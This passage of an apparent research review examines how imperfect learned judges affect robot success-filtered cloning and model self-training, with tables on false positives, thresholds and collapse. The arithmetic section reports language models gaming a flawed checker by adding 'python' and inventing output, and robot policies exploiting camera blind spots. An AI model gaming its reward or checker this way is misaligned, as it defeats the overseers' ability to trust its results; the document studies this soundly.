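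Stronger optimization produced a result similar to the long-run case. In separate experiments, the researchers left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a small component that chose among 24 fixed starting points for the policy's random noise. In one run of these experiments, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

Robometer also classifies an episode as successful when its success probability exceeds .6. On one collection of drawer attempts, that test accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. If a success filter used the same test and those rates held, wrong-drawer failures would start at 14.1% and successes at 17.2%, as above, but the two would be about equally common after one round and the failures more common after two. Luo and colleagues did not run this filter.

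### Predicting the problem before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues use it as a check before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, score each attempt, and compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures can replace. For the drawer, a wrong-object failure can replace any other outcome, so they compare with the average over all attempts.

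In the stacking task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube that sat next to a decoy, and the starting policy chose a cube by its position. Each wrong stack therefore replaced a right one, so wrong stacks had to be compared with successful ones instead. The researchers tried three arrangements of the cubes and predicted trouble in one, where wrong stacks averaged .67 and correct ones .55. Training raised wrong stacks in that arrangement from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero.

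The check was right in all nine studies where they applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In two of the nine, the reward was a repaired version of Robometer's score. To repair the score, the simulator put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place after each attempt, then rendered the images again for Robometer to score. Wrong-drawer failures then averaged .19, below the .27 average for all attempts, and wrong stacks averaged .01. Training on the repaired score cut wrong stacks from 20% to zero and raised success on the stacking task from 19% to 82%.

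The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 used in one training run. But a person or a simulator has to label the attempts correctly, and someone has to know which type of failure to look for. The evidence covers two simulated tasks, and only the drawer task was tried on a real robot.

For success-filtered behavior cloning, the equivalent check would be to label the first round's attempts by type and compare each fᵢ with A and r. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that one check isn't enough, because the acceptance rates can change as the policy learns.

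### Planted errors in arithmetic

Language models allow much cleaner experiments, because researchers can build a judge with exactly the flaw they want to study. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a checker that was always right, then added errors to it. Some errors were random, while others made the checker accept every wrong answer with a certain feature, such as being close to the true value or containing a particular word.

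The table shows how often each model's answer was correct on new problems.

| Wrong answers the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered performance by a few percentage points. Accepting wrong answers only if they contained the word "python" left the models unable to do the task. *Rate or Fate?* finds that wrong answers disappear whenever r is greater than f, but that result applies to random errors, and these experiments show how much worse the outcome can be when errors are not random.

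The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. With "Certainly", a model added the word to the start of its answer and still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. It stopped improving because it was already getting the full reward. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output. This is the same problem as the robot that hovers on purpose. A real attempt at the sum earned a reward only when the answer was right, about one time in five at the start, but the word "python" earned one every time.

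Egashira and colleagues then planted errors triggered by about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. They found that the result depended mostly on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were more accurate than average. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse. Phrases that went with right answers usually limited improvement, even when they were rare at first. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers mostly faded away.

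One checker accepted wrong answers on either side of the true value, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker started with a lower false-positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the model toward consistently guessing too high or too low.

They also varied how often the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped using the trick and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. This fits the rule for repeated filtering, since the checker always accepted correct answers, which eventually replaced a trick that worked half the time.

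Reinforcement learning may exaggerate these effects compared with behavior cloning, because it keeps optimizing for whatever earns the most reward. The planted errors are also simpler than a real judge's. Egashira and colleagues tested a single type of arithmetic problem, while a camera-based judge's blind spot can depend on a combination of lighting, viewpoint and object.

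## Do the errors compound over repeated rounds of collection?

Errors can compound in three ways: each round, the accepted episodes can contain a larger share of failures, the policy can succeed less often, or the judge can miss a larger share of the remaining failures. These don't have to happen together. For example, a policy can improve quickly, and so produce cleaner data, while its judge gets worse at recognizing the few remaining failures.

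The share of failures in the accepted data usually falls over repeated rounds. It can rise if the judge accepts some type of failure more often than it accepts real successes, or if the policy can repeat a convincing failure more reliably than a genuine attempt at the task. Success rates level off or fall in some real-world collection loops, but this also happens when the labels are correct. The clearest evidence of compounding comes from a simulated experiment in which the judge missed a growing share of one type of failure.

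### How the three can diverge

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful episodes in every round. It also accepts 20% of failures in round one, 40% in round two and 60% in round three, because each new policy's failures are harder to spot. The first policy succeeds 40% of the time, and each later policy's success rate equals the share of true successes among the episodes accepted in the previous round.

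| Round | Policy's success rate | Share of failures accepted (f) | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 13% |
| 3 | 87% | 60% | 9% |

The judge's false-positive rate f triples, yet contamination falls by almost two thirds because the policy fails less often and the judge has fewer failures to accept. The policy improves less, however. After round three it would succeed 91% of the time, compared with 98% if f had stayed at 20%.

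As in a single round, filtering makes the policy worse only if f exceeds the recall r. Real policies can also get worse for reasons this calculation leaves out, such as imperfect copying.

### Keeping old episodes or replacing them

In each round, a team has to decide whether to keep or replace the robot's earlier episodes. Tether's neural policies trained on every episode accepted so far, while Mirchandani and colleagues replaced the robot's episodes with the newest batch each time. Most loops also keep the original human demonstrations, which limit the damage from false successes.

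Suppose a team has 100 good demonstrations and adds 300 accepted episodes with a precision of 60%. The accepted episodes include 180 successes and 120 failures, so 280 of the 400 training episodes, or 70%, are good. If demonstrations make up a share d of the training data, then

share of good data = d + (1 − d) × precision

Here d is 25%, and the demonstrations reduce the share of failures from 40% to 30%. This effect weakens as the robot's episodes accumulate. After three rounds of 300 accepted episodes, the demonstrations are only a tenth of the data, and the share of failures is 36%. The team could prevent this by drawing half of the training examples from the demonstrations, which would keep the share of failures at 20% however many accepted episodes there are.

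Whether to keep or replace old episodes depends on whether precision is rising or falling. The table continues the example for three rounds, with 100 demonstrations in every training set.

| Precision in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Good data with only the newest round | Good data with all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 90% | 92.5% | 79% |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 70% | 64% |
| 60%, 45%, 30% | 47.5% | 50.5% |

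Replacing old episodes discards the early rounds, which helps when those rounds contained the most failures. If precision is falling, keeping the old episodes makes the newest failures a smaller share of the data. The advantage of keeping them is small in the last row, though, because the demonstrations also become a smaller share.

The share of good data can overstate how much demonstrations help, because real policies often fail even when they train only on good demonstrations. Demonstrations also help more for some starting positions than for others. If no demonstration starts with the block against the edge of the tray, the data for that position is no cleaner than the accepted episodes.

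### Converging on the judge's idea of success

Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse, a problem called model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when an imperfect verifier, the paper's term for the judge, filters that output first.

Their proofs cover linear regression, which predicts an output y from a list of inputs x using a list of coefficients. The true coefficients θ* are unknown. The verifier has its own estimate, θc, and accepts a generated example if

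|y − xᵀθc| ≤ w‖x‖ + σc

Here xᵀθc is the output that the verifier's estimate predicts, w controls how strict the verifier is, and σc allows for noise. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias. In each round, the current model generates examples, and a new model trains only on those that pass the verifier.

One round can improve the model even if the verifier is somewhat biased. The first model's coefficients are uncertain because it trained on limited real data, and filtering reduces that uncertainty by removing outputs far from the verifier's predictions. The model improves if this reduction outweighs the verifier's bias and enough examples are accepted.

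Over many rounds, the bias takes over. If Dₖ is the average squared distance between the model's coefficients and the verifier's estimate after k rounds, then

Dₖ ≤ ρ²ᵏ D₀ + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks to zero, and the noise does too if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. The model therefore ends up at θc, wherever it started. The verifier's strictness affects only how quickly this happens. An unbiased verifier leads the model to the truth, while a mildly biased one can produce early gains that later stop or reverse.

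A robot placing a block on a mark could show the same pattern. Suppose the judge's camera is off, so that the judge treats a point 1 cm left of the mark as ideal. Each round of filtering halves the distance between that point and the policy's average placement, which starts 3 cm right of the mark. The table shows the average placement in centimeters, with negative numbers to the left of the mark.

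| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted episodes only | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| One quarter accurate demonstrations | 3 | 0.75 | −0.09 | −0.41 | −0.53 | −0.6 |

If the block has to land within 0.7 cm of the mark, the policy trained only on accepted episodes succeeds after rounds two and three, then fails again from round four. The other policy stays within the limit because it also trains on the demonstrations. If the limit were 2 cm, the judge's bias would not cause failures in any round.

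Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in more complex models. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. In each round, a second network, the verifier, chose the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit. The best score was 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued earlier or declined, and retraining without a filter made the images much worse.

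They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Performance improved at first and then leveled off. The filter had access to the human-written summaries, so a plateau doesn't necessarily mean the filter is poor.

### The value of fresh data

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied a loop in which some of the training data is real and the rest comes from the previous model. They used a simple language model that estimates the probability of each possible next word by counting examples. If a share α of each round's data is real, the model's average squared error after round t is

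eₜ = (n₀ / nₜ) e₀ + ((nₜ − 1) / nₜ)(1 − α)² eₜ₋₁

where nₜ is the number of examples in that round. The first term is the error from having a limited sample, and the second is the error carried over from the previous model.

With 1,000 examples in every round, the error settles at 1.3 times its starting value if half of the data is fresh, and at 2.3 times if a quarter is. With no fresh data, it eventually reaches 1,000 times its starting value. If the number of examples grows every round and the share of fresh data stays above a fixed minimum, the error falls to zero, even though training doesn't distinguish the real examples from the others.

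Fresh data means newly collected data, not reused original examples. Without it, keeping all earlier data limits the damage. If every round is the same size, the error stays below about 2.6 times its starting value, but the model doesn't become meaningfully better than the first one. Bakshi and Chakraborty saw the same pattern when they trained a small language model on movie plots. Training only on the model's own output led to collapse, while accumulating data prevented severe damage but brought no improvement. They also tested two mixtures with fresh plots, but they report those results inconsistently, so it isn't clear which mixture helped.

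Their formula for filtering with an imperfect classifier is the precision formula, with r as the share of real examples that the classifier keeps and f as the share of generated examples that it wrongly keeps. Even for the best possible classifier, r − f can't exceed the total variation distance between the real data and the model's output, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. As the model improves, its output looks more like the real data and becomes harder for the classifier to filter out.

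This resembles a judge that misses a growing share of the remaining failures, but a robot's failures don't necessarily become harder to recognize as they become rarer. For example, a cube on the floor looks like a failure whether it ends up there in half of the attempts or one in a hundred.

### Where robots break the assumptions

The most important difference from Bakshi and Chakraborty's theory is that a robot's own practice can contain new information. Their result that a model can't improve without fresh data assumes that its output reveals nothing new about the truth. But a robot's attempt has a physical outcome, and a judge that is right about that outcome more often than not adds information that the demonstrations lacked. In Yi and colleagues' theory, the verifier provides this information, and without it each model would be the previous one plus noise.

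The convergence result requires the number of accepted examples to grow without limit, with equal numbers in every direction in which the coefficients can vary. Robot teams often collect a few hundred episodes per round, and the hardest starting positions produce the fewest successes. The image generator's verifier caused a related problem by rejecting more of the images that were hard to generate, which reduced variety.

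Both theories also measure distance from a single correct answer. A robot can often complete a task in several ways, and small errors may not matter if the block still lands in the bowl. A judge of robot episodes is more complicated than a verifier with one ideal point, since the failures it accepts from one camera may be unrelated to those it accepts from another. The earlier analysis of filtering by failure type fits that case better, but it assumes exact copying, which neural policies don't achieve.

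### Fewer failures, but harder ones

Guan and colleagues tested whether a judge's labels can get worse when its mistakes don't affect training. In their simulated tray task, the policy learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. The 27B judge labeled every attempt using a front view of the tray.

They ran this loop with 20 random seeds and compared the resulting policy with one that never trained and one refitted to every attempt, successful or not. The results cover 10,000 attempts per policy over five rounds.

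| Measure | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers (cube still in the gripper), as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim, as a share of hovers | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

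Training on true successes made undetected hovers much rarer, but the judge accepted half of those that remained, compared with 31.1% without training. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 9.7 to 28.1 percentage points.

The tray's rim is 20 mm above the floor and the camera looks at it from a low angle, so when a cube hovers with its bottom below the rim, the rim hides the gap and the cube looks as if it's resting on the floor.

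In a separate test with the same 40 scenes, the judge accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. With an overhead camera, it accepted none of the low hovers. It accepted 16 of them with a side camera and all 160 with an oblique camera.

The judge didn't change in the main experiment. It accepted 86% of below-rim hovers without policy training and 90% with training on true successes. It accepted 6% and 5% of higher hovers, respectively. Its overall miss rate rose because more of the remaining hovers were below the rim.

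Guan and colleagues suggest that this happened because their policy uses the same height settings whether or not it releases the cube. Low placements were more likely to succeed, so training lowered the height of all attempts, including the few in which the gripper held on to the cube. Refitting the policy to all attempts raised the judge's miss rate by 10.3 points, and selecting only true successes added another 8.6 points. More than half of the increase came from how the team fitted the policy. A neural policy might not link the heights of attempts that release the cube and attempts that don't, and the experiment covers only one judge, one task and one camera.

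### Why both denominators matter

The share of attempts that are accepted hovers shows how much the judge could contaminate the training data. If the judge accepted every success, as it did on the team's test images for this setting, and only hovers counted as failures, contamination would be about 7% for the untrained policy and 0.9% for the policy trained on true successes.

The growing miss rate couldn't have reversed this improvement. Hovers fell to 1.8% of attempts, so even if the judge had accepted every one, it would have let through fewer than the 5.0% it let through before training.

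The share of hovers that the judge accepts shows how useful it is for catching or removing the remaining failures. An operator who relied on the judge for alerts would miss half of the remaining hovers. Filtering would also remove hovers more slowly. If the judge accepts all successes and 31% of hovers, one round of exact copying cuts the ratio of hovers to successes by 69%. If it accepts 50% of hovers, the ratio falls by only half.

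In a related run over the same five rounds with 20 seeds, hovers made up 4.7% of attempts when the judge chose the training data, compared with 1.8% with correct labels and 15.9% without training. The judge accepted 48% of hovers in its own loop and 49% in the loop with correct labels, so its mistakes slowed the removal of hovers but didn't make the remaining ones harder to detect. In the final round, the success rate was 96.3% with the judge's labels and 97.5% with correct ones.

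### Real loops with accurate labels

A loop can stop improving for reasons other than false positives. Mirchandani and colleagues compared the effect of adding 100 to 500 of a robot's own successes per task with the effect of adding human demonstrations.

| Task | Fewer demonstrations | Fewer demonstrations plus the robot's successes | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on peg, simulated | 15.5% (10) | 16% | 44.5% (50) |
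| Soup can in basket, simulated | 16.5% (2) | 45.5% | 54.5% (5) |
| Book in caddy, simulated | 40.5% (2) | 33% | 51.5% (5) |
| Stacked bowls, simulated | 50.5% (2) | 54% | 83% (5) |
| Red mug on plate, simulated | 58% (2) | 82.5% | 79% (5) |
| Tape on hook, real | 44% (20) | 46% | 80% (50) |
| Nut on peg, real | 44% (50) | 64% | 53% (100) |

Averaged across the seven tasks, the success rate is 38% with fewer demonstrations, 49% with the robot's successes added and 64% with more demonstrations. The gap between the last two partly reflects how many demonstrations the researchers chose to add. But three extra demonstrations helped more than 100 of the robot's own successes on three of the four tasks where the researchers compared the two.

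They also repeated the loop for up to four rounds. Each round replaced the robot's old episodes with new ones, and human demonstrations made up half of the training examples.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can in basket, 2 | 16.5% | 45.5% | 60% | 78% | |
| Soup can in basket, 5 | 54.5% | 84% | 82.5% | 82% | |
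| Book in caddy, 5 | 51.5% | 64% | 74.3% | 72% | |
| Square nut on peg, simulated, 50 | 44.5% | 38.5% | 36% | 35% | 35% |
| Tape on hook, real, 20 | 44% | 55% | 50% | | |
| Nut on peg, real, 50 | 47% | 57% | 46% | | |

The labels came from the simulator in the simulated tasks and from the team's nearly error-free color rules in the real tasks, so false positives can't explain the declines. Chance may explain some of them, since each real result comes from 100 trials, and two equally good policies can differ by up to about 14 points over that many trials.

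Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that performance on the simulated nut task got worse because small changes in the robot's actions add up at the difficult insertion step. The policies became better at moving the nut but worse at finishing the task. Collecting new demonstrations from the starting positions of failed attempts helped, but collecting more of the robot's own successes near those positions did not.

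The robot's successes were more useful when they came from new situations. Adding 50 of its successes with a new roll of tape to 50 demonstrations raised its success rate with that roll from 27% to 51%. Practising in the same conditions every round may therefore exhaust what the robot can learn from its own successes, even if every label is correct.

A change in the environment can also look like compounding errors. Mirchandani and colleagues ran a fixed policy that hung an oven mitt on a hook, and its success rate fell over several hundred attempts in a day. It recovered after the mitt rested for several hours, probably because repeated handling had temporarily deformed the fabric. If they had been retraining the policy during that time, they could have mistaken the decline for an effect of bad training data.

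### The chess robot

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) tested success-filtered behavior cloning on a simulated arm that moves a chess king between named squares. The starting policy was π0.5, a large model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. A trial counted as a success if the king stood upright with its center inside the target square and the arm returned to rest. The simulator graded every trial, so the labels were correct.

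The two rounds in the study were separate tests at different scales, not consecutive rounds of the same loop. In the smaller test, a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded in 32% of 1,000 practice attempts. In the larger test, a policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations succeeded in 60% of 10,000 attempts. Kripner and Straka then trained a new policy on the demonstrations and the successful attempts.

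Any advantage the new policies had over policies trained only on the demonstrations, for the same number of updates, was small enough to be due to chance. Filtered cloning was about three percentage points ahead at two intermediate amounts of training, but not at the largest. Methods that also learned from failed attempts did no better, and neither did corrections from an automatic coach. Each setting had only one training run, so small gains could have gone unnoticed.

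The same experiments show that training choices can easily hide or imitate the effect of new data. With 10,000 demonstrations, one policy succeeded in 29% of trials before the end of training, and in 60% after the researchers gradually reduced the size of its updates to zero over the last 10% of training. A policy that continued at the original update size reached 49%. If a team changed its training schedule between rounds, the resulting differences in success rate could be much larger than those caused by the judge.

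### Twenty-seven rounds with SmolVLA

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent runs robot-learning experiments without supervision. In one campaign, the agent tried to raise the success rate of SmolVLA, a small robot policy, to 70% on ten simulated tasks, but did not reach that target in 27 rounds.

In each of the 27 rounds, the agent could choose a different way to improve the policy, such as training longer, rebalancing the data or combining the weights of several networks. Imitating the policy's own episodes was one of many methods it tried, and Yu doesn't say how the agent labeled those episodes. The campaign therefore offers little evidence about false successes.

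Yu's results show how noisy testing can make performance appear to decline. The starting policy had a reported success rate of 55%. In the third round, a combination of networks scored 63% over 100 test episodes. None of the later methods beat it, and most scored between 47% and 55%. But when Yu retested the supposed best policy over 1,200 episodes, it succeeded 56.5% of the time.

Picking the highest score from 27 noisy tests favors lucky results. Yu calculated that, with 100 episodes per test, the winner's score would be about 9.8 percentage points too high. A team that compares later policies with that inflated score may conclude that repeated training is damaging the policy when its performance has barely changed.

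## How strict should the judge be?

Most learned judges give each episode a score, such as the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the word "yes", and accept episodes that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove episodes from the accepted set, so the recall r and the false-positive rate f fall together. The accepted data usually becomes cleaner, because failures tend to score lower than successes, but there is less of it and it often covers fewer ways of doing the task.

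### One threshold, measured

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, the large policy used in the chess experiment, on five real-robot tasks, including stacking blocks, opening a book and drawing a circle. The team labeled 50 real attempts per task itself. A world model (a network that predicts what the cameras will see after each action) then generated 500 imagined attempts per task, and a small vision-language model judged each one from 16 frames. The team trained the policy on the real successes and the accepted imagined attempts.

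When the team asked the judge for a plain yes or no, it accepted too many failures, so they accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 episodes they had labeled by hand.

| | Plain yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |
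| Recall (r) | 68% | 45% |
| False-positive rate (f) | 44% | 11% |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 65% |

The stricter rule rejected six of the eight failures that the looser rule had accepted, but also five of the 15 successes it had accepted. The number of correct verdicts rose only from 25 to 26, so accuracy barely reflects the change.

The sample contains only 18 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for the stricter rule's f runs from about 1% to 35%. The precision figures also depend on the share of successful episodes, which was 55% in this sample. On the drawing task, π0.5 succeeded only 22% of the time before practice. If the same error rates held there, the plain rule would keep 75 successes and 173 failures from 500 attempts. The stricter rule would keep 50 successes and 43 failures, so nearly half of the attempts it accepted would still be failures.

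Average success across the five tasks rose from 46.0% to 74.4% after one round and 86.8% after two. When the policy trained only on the real successes, the average reached 64.8% and then 75.2%, so the imagined attempts helped even though the judge was imperfect. We don't know how much of the gain came from the threshold, because the team's further comparisons changed the amount and source of the data but not the threshold.

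A threshold also can't remove errors in the imagined video itself. If the video shows a failed attempt succeeding, a judge that interprets it correctly will accept the attempt, however strict the judge is. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions inside a world model and checked 20 interactions that had failed on the real robot. When trained only on expert recordings, the world model showed 11 of them succeeding. After training on the policy's own attempts, including failures, it showed one succeeding.

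### The cost in attempts

A policy succeeds in a share p of its attempts and the judge recognizes a share r of those successes, so the average number of attempts needed for each true success that the judge keeps is

attempts per kept success = 1 / (rp)

| Policy's success rate | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 40 | 67 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 10 | 17 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

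A strict judge slows data collection most when the policy is weak, which is also when a loose judge lets in the most failures. Tether's robot made about 75 attempts an hour. At that rate, collecting 500 accepted successes from a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would take 37 hours with a judge whose recall is 0.9, and 111 hours with one whose recall is 0.3.

Having a person check the accepted episodes can sometimes replace those 74 extra hours. Suppose the judge is lenient, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.15. Over the 37 hours it would accept about 833 episodes, of which 333 are failures. At ten seconds per episode, a person could check all 833 and remove the failures in a little over two hours. This only works when the outcome is visible in the recording.

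A strict threshold is easier to justify for imagined attempts than for attempts on a real arm, because generating another video uses computing time but doesn't need a robot. The number of attempts still matters. When Guo and colleagues halved the imagined attempts on the drawing task from 500 to 250, the policy's success rate fell noticeably.

### Losing a kind of success

The calculation above treats all successes alike, but a strict judge usually rejects some kinds more than others, such as those in which the arm hides the object from the camera. Repeated filtering then removes those ways of succeeding from the policy, for the same reason that it removes failures.

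Suppose a robot puts a block in a bowl from the front in half of its successes and from the side in the other half. The judge accepts 90% of the front placements and 45% of the side placements. If the policy copies the accepted successes in proportion, the ratio of side to front placements halves in each round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side placements, as a share of successes | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |

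Every accepted episode in this example is a true success, so precision is 100%. The success rate may not fall if the tests use only positions that the robot can reach from the front. It falls when a block sits against a wall and the robot can reach it only from the side.

Keeping the original demonstrations in the training data limits the narrowing. If they make up a quarter of every training set and half of them show side placements, the share of side placements settles at about 22% instead of vanishing. This can only preserve behaviors that appear in the demonstrations.

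A real-robot experiment shows how a rare behavior can spread when the judge does recognize it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, used reinforcement learning on attempts generated by a world model. In one task, a robot had to put a bowl on a plate. All the demonstrations approached the bowl from the left, but the cloned policy very occasionally approached from the right, usually unstably. When a right-side attempt succeeded, the judge rewarded it, and training made the right-side approach the policy's usual one. Success with π0.5 on the real robot rose from 51.7% to 83.3%.

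A judge that accepted only attempts resembling the demonstrations would have rejected the approach before it could spread. With filtering too, the policy learns nothing from successes the judge rejects.

### Are false positives always the worse mistake?

Experiments in reinforcement learning suggest that rewarding failures usually harms learning more than leaving successes unrewarded. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) found this in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* when they deliberately flipped some of the rewards in control tasks.

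Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, a study of simulated agents that follow instructions. Agents that learned from a vision-language model's rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The researchers found that the model tended to reward behavior that did not follow the instruction, and that these false positives did more harm than false negatives.

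Neither experiment filtered episodes, and the size of the asymmetry doesn't transfer directly. The method of Zhang and colleagues makes the difference easy to calculate. Their judge gives each attempt a reward R of 1 or 0, and training compares the attempts in a group by rescaling the rewards:

rescaled reward = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If the judge accepts two attempts out of eight, each accepted attempt gets 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. A false positive therefore pushes the policy toward a failed attempt three times as strongly as a missed success pushes it away from a good one. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the numbers become 0.58 and −1.73, and a missed success does more damage. So in this kind of reinforcement learning, which error does more damage depends on how often the judge accepts.

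In success-filtered behavior cloning, a missed success never trains the policy away from good behavior, whatever the judge's acceptance rate. The policy loses a training example, and its range of behavior may narrow if the judge keeps missing the same kind of success. The policy still copies accepted failures, so false positives are usually worse than false negatives here too, unless good episodes are scarce.

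### Too strict to learn

A very strict judge can leave a policy with too little to learn from. With the rescaled reward, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts if the judge rejects all of them, because the rewards are all equal. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time and the judge accepts no failures, the judge rejects every attempt in 20% of groups of eight when its recall is 0.9, and in 61% when its recall is 0.3. Similarly, a filtering loop adds no training episodes for a starting position if the judge rejects every episode that begins there.

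Zhang and colleagues aimed for high recall with reasonably clean positives, and two of their runs with different reward models illustrate why. One collapsed as its reward model's precision fell, and the other failed to improve with a low-recall reward model. These were also reinforcement learning runs, so they don't show where to set a filter's threshold.

Their instructions to the judge balance the two errors in words instead of with a number. For a task where the robot pulls a tissue from a box, they tell the judge to accept a partial pull if the tissue visibly moves outward, but to require a clear grip and count the attempt as a failure if nothing moves. They also warn it, "Do not give a success easily."

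The judge then voted five times on each attempt, and the majority decided. Changing the number of yes votes required is another way to set strictness. The table shows how often an attempt passes if each vote has a fixed probability of being yes.

| Chance of "yes" on each vote | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 94% | 74% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 59% |

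If the first row is a typical failure and the second a typical success, a majority vote lowers both error rates. Requiring all five votes rejects almost every such failure, but also two thirds of the successes. Voting doesn't help with failures that the judge usually accepts. A failure that it accepts nine times in ten, as in the last row, is even more likely to pass a majority vote, and passes a unanimous vote more often than the typical success does.

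### When strictness helped and when it backfired

The most direct evidence about thresholds in a filtering loop comes from the simulated stacking and tray tasks of Guan and colleagues. Their judges normally accepted an attempt when the probability of "yes" was at least 0.5. Before training, the team also chose a second threshold for each of the eight settings: the lowest at which the judge accepted at most 5% of the failure type it most often mistook for success in that setting.

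The table compares the two thresholds with a third method, in which the judge also used a second camera to check accepted attempts. The AUROC column measures how well the judge's scores separate successes from its most troublesome type of failure. Success rates are averages of five runs. These runs predate those in the shuffled-error comparison, so some starting figures differ slightly.

| Judge, task, camera | AUROC | Chosen threshold | Success, usual threshold | Success, chosen threshold | Success, second camera |
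|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, stack, oblique | 0.988 | 0.998 | 85.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 27B, stack, oblique | 0.970 | 0.984 | 87.0% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| 27B, tray, oblique | 0.980 | 0.915 | 84.6% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| 8B, tray, front | 0.485 | 0.993 | 75.6% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| 8B, tray, oblique | 0.820 | 0.993 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| 27B, stack, front | 0.652 | 0.967 | 95.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
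| 8B, stack, front | 0.940 | 0.995 | 91.4% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
| 27B, tray, front | – | 0.223 | 95.6% | 94.6% | 97.4% |

In the first three settings, the stricter threshold raised success by 10.6 to 11.4 percentage points, almost to the 97.0% reached with correct labels. The judge's scores separated successes from the troublesome failures well, so the judge could reject most of those failures and still keep enough successes.

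The 8B judge on the front-camera stacking task also had a high AUROC, but at its threshold of 0.995 it accepted only about a third of the successes in the test images. Success after training fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a judge can rank most success-failure pairs correctly and still score many successes just below a very strict cutoff.

Part of the fall may come from how the team retrained its policy. Each refit estimates the probabilities of aiming at the goal and of releasing the cube as

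(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of kept attempts that made the choice and n is the number of kept attempts that faced it. With few attempts, the estimate moves toward 50% even if every kept attempt was perfect. The starting policy stacked the cube in 57% of sampled attempts, so a judge that keeps a third of the successes would keep about 19 of the first 100 attempts. The refitted policy would then aim at the goal 95% of the time and release the cube 95% of the time, for a success rate of at most 91%. With only five kept attempts, the limit would be about 73%.

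The smoothing therefore explains the whole drop only if the judge kept far fewer attempts during training than expected from its results on the test images. Otherwise, the kept successes must also have been a poor sample of the successful attempts. A neural policy doesn't use this formula, but it too has less to learn from when the judge discards most of the policy's successes.

The team also asked the judge a separate question, whether the gripper was still holding the cube, and rejected the attempt if the answer was yes. This raised success from 87.0% to 97.8% for the 27B judge in the stacking task with the oblique camera, but lowered it to 71.0% in the setting where the strict threshold had also failed.

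The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.223 to 0.998, so a threshold that works for one judge and camera may not work for another. Guo and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 would have been too low to meet the 5% limit in seven of these eight settings.

### A higher threshold can strengthen a blind spot

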